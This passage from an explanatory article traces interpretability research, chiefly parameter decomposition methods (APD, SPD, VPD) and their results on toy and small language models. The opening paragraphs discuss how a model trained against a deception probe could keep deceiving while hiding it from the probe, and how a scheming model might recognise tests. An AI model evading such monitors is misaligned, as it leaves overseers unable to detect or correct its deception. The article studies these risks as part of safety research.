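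To illustrate the objection, suppose developers train a model to lower its score on a deception probe. The model can do this by becoming honest, or by continuing to deceive while representing the deception in a form the probe does not detect. The training rewards both outcomes equally. In the second case, the developers still have a deceptive model and can no longer use the probe to detect its deception. This would defeat Apollo's intended purpose for interpretability.

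Goodfire's answer is that if developers add a penalty that conflicts with what the rest of the training rewards, the model is likely to find a way round it. The company would therefore rather shape what the model learns in the first place. In its hallucination work, the detector also read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not improve its score by disguising its own activations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the open-problems review, defended research on training with model internals as a normal part of safety work.

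The frozen copy prevents the most obvious way for the model to evade detection, but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that look true to the copy. For hallucinations, researchers can check for this by comparing the model's statements with the facts. For scheming, there may be no such independent check, because the model is hiding its aims and may recognise the test. Goodfire's result is therefore good evidence that the technique can reduce factual errors, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe to use against deception.

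## Parameter decomposition at Goodfire

Bushnaq announced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) on 27 June 2025, five months after APD. SPD kept APD's aims but changed what counts as a part of the network and how researchers identify the parts needed for a given input. In *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, Goodfire thanked the team's colleagues at Apollo, "where much of the foundational work was carried out".

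### How SPD works

Every APD component was as large as the whole network. SPD instead splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so storing one with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition.

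SPD also doesn't use gradient attributions or the preset number k. For each subcomponent, it trains a tiny network to predict the subcomponent's causal importance on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 1, removing any part of the subcomponent would change the original network's output. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove all or part of the subcomponent without changing that output.

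A training step goes as follows:

1. The original network processes an input x.
2. The tiny networks predict an importance gᵢ(x) for every subcomponent i.
3. SPD draws a random number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by mᵢ = gᵢ(x) + (1 − gᵢ(x))·rᵢ. An important subcomponent therefore stays whole, and an unimportant one shrinks by a random amount.
4. The network processes x again with these altered weights.
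5. SPD adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictions to reduce three things: the change in the output, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and the total importance, Σᵢ gᵢ(x)ᵖ.

Goodfire compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower without bringing it down. The random draws test a sample of the possible removals, while APD only estimated their effects.

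In the earlier dog, river and French network, suppose each feature has one subcomponent and the text mentions only a dog. The dog subcomponent might then have an importance of 1 and the others 0. If the random draw keeps half of the river weights and a fifth of the French ones, the three outputs before the last step are 1, −0.25 and −0.1. The last step replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives 1, 0 and 0, the same as before. If the dog subcomponent also had an importance of 0 and the draw kept half of its weights, the first output would fall to 0.25, because the network uses those weights twice. Training would then raise the dog subcomponent's importance and leave the other two at 0.

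### Results on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues first tried SPD on the network with five features and two hidden numbers, using 20 subcomponents. They did not specify how many features there were, but five subcomponents each learned the weights for one feature, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The directions matched the true ones to three decimal places and the lengths were 99.3% of the correct values, so SPD avoided the shortening seen with APD.

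They then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two halves of the network. This is close to the test that Sharkey had suggested to Filan. SPD found the same five subcomponents plus two for the identity matrix, which has rank two and so needs at least two. APD failed on this model.

SPD also corrected an APD result. In the model that performs 100 computations with 50 neurons, APD had split both the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights into 100 components. SPD split only the incoming weights that way. It found 50 subcomponents in the outgoing weights, but they were active together on most inputs, which suggests that they form a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong about the outgoing weights because of a poor choice of the setting k.

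A commenter on the announcement objected that this decomposition reveals very little, because the incoming weights read 100 separate directions from a space with 1,000 dimensions, which is easy, and SPD returned the more interesting outgoing weights as one undivided block. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that an undivided block is the right answer if the network applies one transformation to everything. They expected networks to use outgoing weights like this, since reading each result out separately would add a lot of noise. They conceded that the model was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped", because it was not computing in superposition after all.

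SPD removed APD's memory problem and its dependence on attributions, and it could handle a three-layer network that APD could not. It was still sensitive to its settings, though less than APD. Researchers also had to group the subcomponents into full mechanisms afterwards, because a mechanism may have a rank above one or involve several layers. In toy models they could do this by eye because they already knew the mechanisms.

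The first extension to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, came from outside Goodfire. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) pointed out that SPD's importance predictions ignored context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", both uses of "bank" would get the same score. They gave the predictor the other words as input, then decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the symbol after it. SPD recovered the expected two-step mechanism, using one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the copied symbol's identity.

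Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and hardly affected the other. The model still answered Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. This is useful evidence that independent researchers can make SPD work, but a decomposition based on two sentences explains very little of GPT-2. Christensen and Smith also noted that it is hard to establish the correct decomposition even for small transformers.

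### From random to adversarial masking

The team published its next method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. The V comes from "adversarial", since APD was taken. The main change is that VPD removes the supposedly unimportant subcomponents in the most damaging way it can find, as well as at random.

Suppose a network has 100 pairs of subcomponents, and in each pair one adds 1 to an output and the other subtracts 1. Removing all 200 changes nothing, so a method that tested only that removal could treat them all as unimportant. Random masks typically shift the output by only about 4, because the errors mostly cancel, but removing just the subtracting half shifts it by 100. VPD searches for such cases by repeatedly adjusting the masks to increase the error, then trains the decomposition to reduce the error under those masks.

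Another reason Bushnaq and colleagues give for the strict test is that it excludes lookup tables. A table with a separate component for every training text could reproduce the outputs without explaining anything, as could the unrelated networks that APD had to rule out. The test also lets researchers combine explanations, because the parts needed for one text should not disrupt the network's behaviour on another.

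VPD also penalises subcomponents for being important on too many inputs. The team had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was strongly positive or strongly negative. Rank-one subcomponents can still do this, but the penalty encourages separating the jobs. The team also introduced a more powerful importance predictor, which uses information from every layer and every word at once, and an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents. They rarely used the grouping because most subcomponents could be understood individually.

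### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the tables that convert between words and numbers. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them were important for each token (a word or part of a word).

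With all its subcomponents, the decomposed model predicts text almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training, so much of what it learned depends on weights that VPD marks as unimportant. The team cites an equivalent figure of 10% for GPT-4 when an SAE with 16 million dictionary items replaced a single layer, though such different models are hard to compare.

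The decomposition also fails under a determined search for bad masks. After 20 steps, the output differs from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of predictions. After 320 steps it differs by 40, while uniform guessing would differ by less than 11. The team doesn't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of noise in otherwise idle circuits. But it doesn't know how much robustness is enough, and it thinks it can do considerably better.

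### The comparison with transcoders

The team compared VPD with transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, using a few items from a large dictionary. When the researchers replaced the same four layers with each method's version, VPD preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This held under three ways of counting the active parts.

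This comparison favoured VPD because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the team trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. Its remaining advantage was that it still did reasonably well on an objective it wasn't trained on, while the transcoders did not.

To measure interpretability, the team showed a language model several texts that activated a given part and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. It was clearly better at avoiding feature splitting, which Sharkey had criticised in SAEs. Transcoders used nearly every item in their dictionaries, whether there were 4,000 or 32,000, while VPD used 6,500–7,000 subcomponents even when the team increased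 the number available eightfold.

VPD can also decompose attention layers, which move information between words in a transformer. This has been difficult with SAEs and transcoders. Each attention layer has several "heads" that work in parallel, and researchers usually study them one at a time. Using VPD, the team found a single pair of subcomponents, spread over several heads, that makes the model attend to recent words. When they removed one of the pair, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended to them.

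The pair is active on nearly every token, so VPD can find mechanisms that are almost always in use. But Bushnaq and colleagues told a reader that VPD would have trouble separating several such mechanisms in the same layer, so Filan's worry about the steering wheel and the speedometer still applies.

### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest influences on this prediction back through the weights.

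One set of subcomponents carries information about gender. In the first layer, the word "princess" activates a subcomponent that also responds to female names and text about women, along with some unrelated scientific text. In the last layer, an attention subcomponent copies this information from "princess" to the position of "lost", as part of the model's general attention to the previous word. Another subcomponent then turns it into a prediction of "her". When the researchers removed this last subcomponent from the original model, the top prediction became "his".

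The other influence starts from "lost". Two subcomponents in the third layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely to follow.

Six subcomponents are enough for both routes, and by themselves they raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the team searched for the most damaging way to restore parts of what it had removed, the probability fell below 0.0005. Withstanding such a search much better took 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six can produce the right answer, but they are not the whole mechanism, because something also has to suppress other tendencies in the rest of the network. The team did not try to explain all 150.

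The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" also gave six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it treats male pronouns as the default.

Many interpretability methods look for a small part of a network that can reproduce a behaviour, but few test that part against an adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most published small circuits.

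### The right kind of description

Sharkey and his co-authors have a more basic doubt about their approach. They want a short description of the network's computation. VPD instead looks for the shortest description of the weights that the network uses on each input, which Bushnaq and colleagues call "merely a proxy measure" for that goal. A few simple sets of weights can still interact in complicated ways when their results pass through the network's nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The team has no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

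The traced routes have the same limitation. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular sentence, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. The team estimates these influences with gradients, which can mislead here as they did in APD. Early measurements suggest the interactions are simpler than they might have been, but the team says this evidence is far from conclusive.

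### Removing German

Editing a model is a good way to test an explanation of what its weights do, because edits based on a wrong explanation should have unexpected effects. In the VPD paper, the team changed one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights, did better with 947 training examples. The team acknowledged that it had picked an easy case.

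In June, Bushnaq (2026), in *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, tried the more ambitious task of destroying the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Bushnaq kept the subcomponents fixed and trained only the numbers that multiply them, at first for the 16 subcomponents that seemed most specific to German.

The instructions mistakenly asked only for English to be preserved, and both LoRA and the 16-number version often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. Bushnaq then read the labels a language model had written for the 16 subcomponents. Most concerned foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone.

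Training only the single number attached to that subcomponent flipped the number's sign and made the model's predictions of German no better than random guessing, with little damage to English. This took about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRA. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although nothing in the training protected them. A LoRA restricted to the same weight matrix still damaged them, so the benefit did not come just from editing the right matrix. Italian was damaged, and a closer look showed that the subcomponent was not specific to German.

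The figure of four tokens makes the method look better than it is, as Bushnaq admits, because the decomposition had already processed a lot of German. The protection of French and Spanish is more impressive. Bushnaq could see from the labels why the first attempt was too broad and fix it, which LoRA doesn't allow. The damage to Italian shows that a wrong label can still mislead.

Heimersheim, who had worked on APD at Apollo, asked whether an SAE would have done just as well, since it would also have been trained on plenty of German and its features could have been labelled. He expected VPD to do better but wanted to know by how much. Bushnaq answered that the comparison would not be easy, because an SAE's features are directions in the activations and do not correspond to particular weights. One could subtract a "German" direction from the activations, but doing so constantly would also disrupt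 the model's processing of other languages. Researchers could instead use the SAE to detect when its German feature is active and subtract the direction only then. Until somebody tests this, the experiment shows that VPD's subcomponents are useful for editing, but not that they are more useful than SAE features.

### Larger models

In May 2026 the team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The first outside test on larger models was discouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared VPD with the paper's own method on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, using the same kind of odd-one-out test. On Gemma, VPD scored 0.20, the same as random guessing, while the paper's method scored 0.62. VPD's subcomponents also overlapped heavily, with many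 active on the same tokens.

Cao and colleagues blame the way VPD is trained. Its training signal comes mainly from each subcomponent's effect on the model's final output, and in a deep model this signal has to pass back through many layers. They added a training signal at the matrix itself, which improved VPD, but it still performed worse than their method.

Their method ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations, so it partly returns to the approach Sharkey's team had wanted to leave behind. It also drops two of VPD's requirements, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the unused ones can be removed in any combination. Those requirements should stop a decomposition from introducing structure that the network doesn't have, and the odd-one-out test doesn't check for that. The researchers were also testing a rival to their own method, and VPD's developers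 might have found better settings. Still, a score no better than chance is a serious problem for a method meant to make weights understandable.

Others question whether networks need to be decomposed like this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, and related work by the research organisation Transluce suggest that many neurons have a single meaning that researchers had missed. In response, Heimersheim accepts that some neurons are easier to interpret than people thought, but doubts that neurons will be enough, because language models seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons.

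Goodfire has published its code, but nobody appears to have repeated the full VPD decomposition independently, and by December 2026 there was no sign of a complete decomposition of a larger language model. The model the team decomposed is about half the size of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Qwen-3-8B is about 120 times larger than the decomposed model, and the Llama model on which Apollo tested its deception probes is about 1,000 times larger. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but some open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many as the decomposed model. Because the decomposed model struggles to write coherent text, it can't scheme, so researchers haven't yet been able to test whether VPD can find the kind of mechanism that Apollo's founders most wanted to detect.
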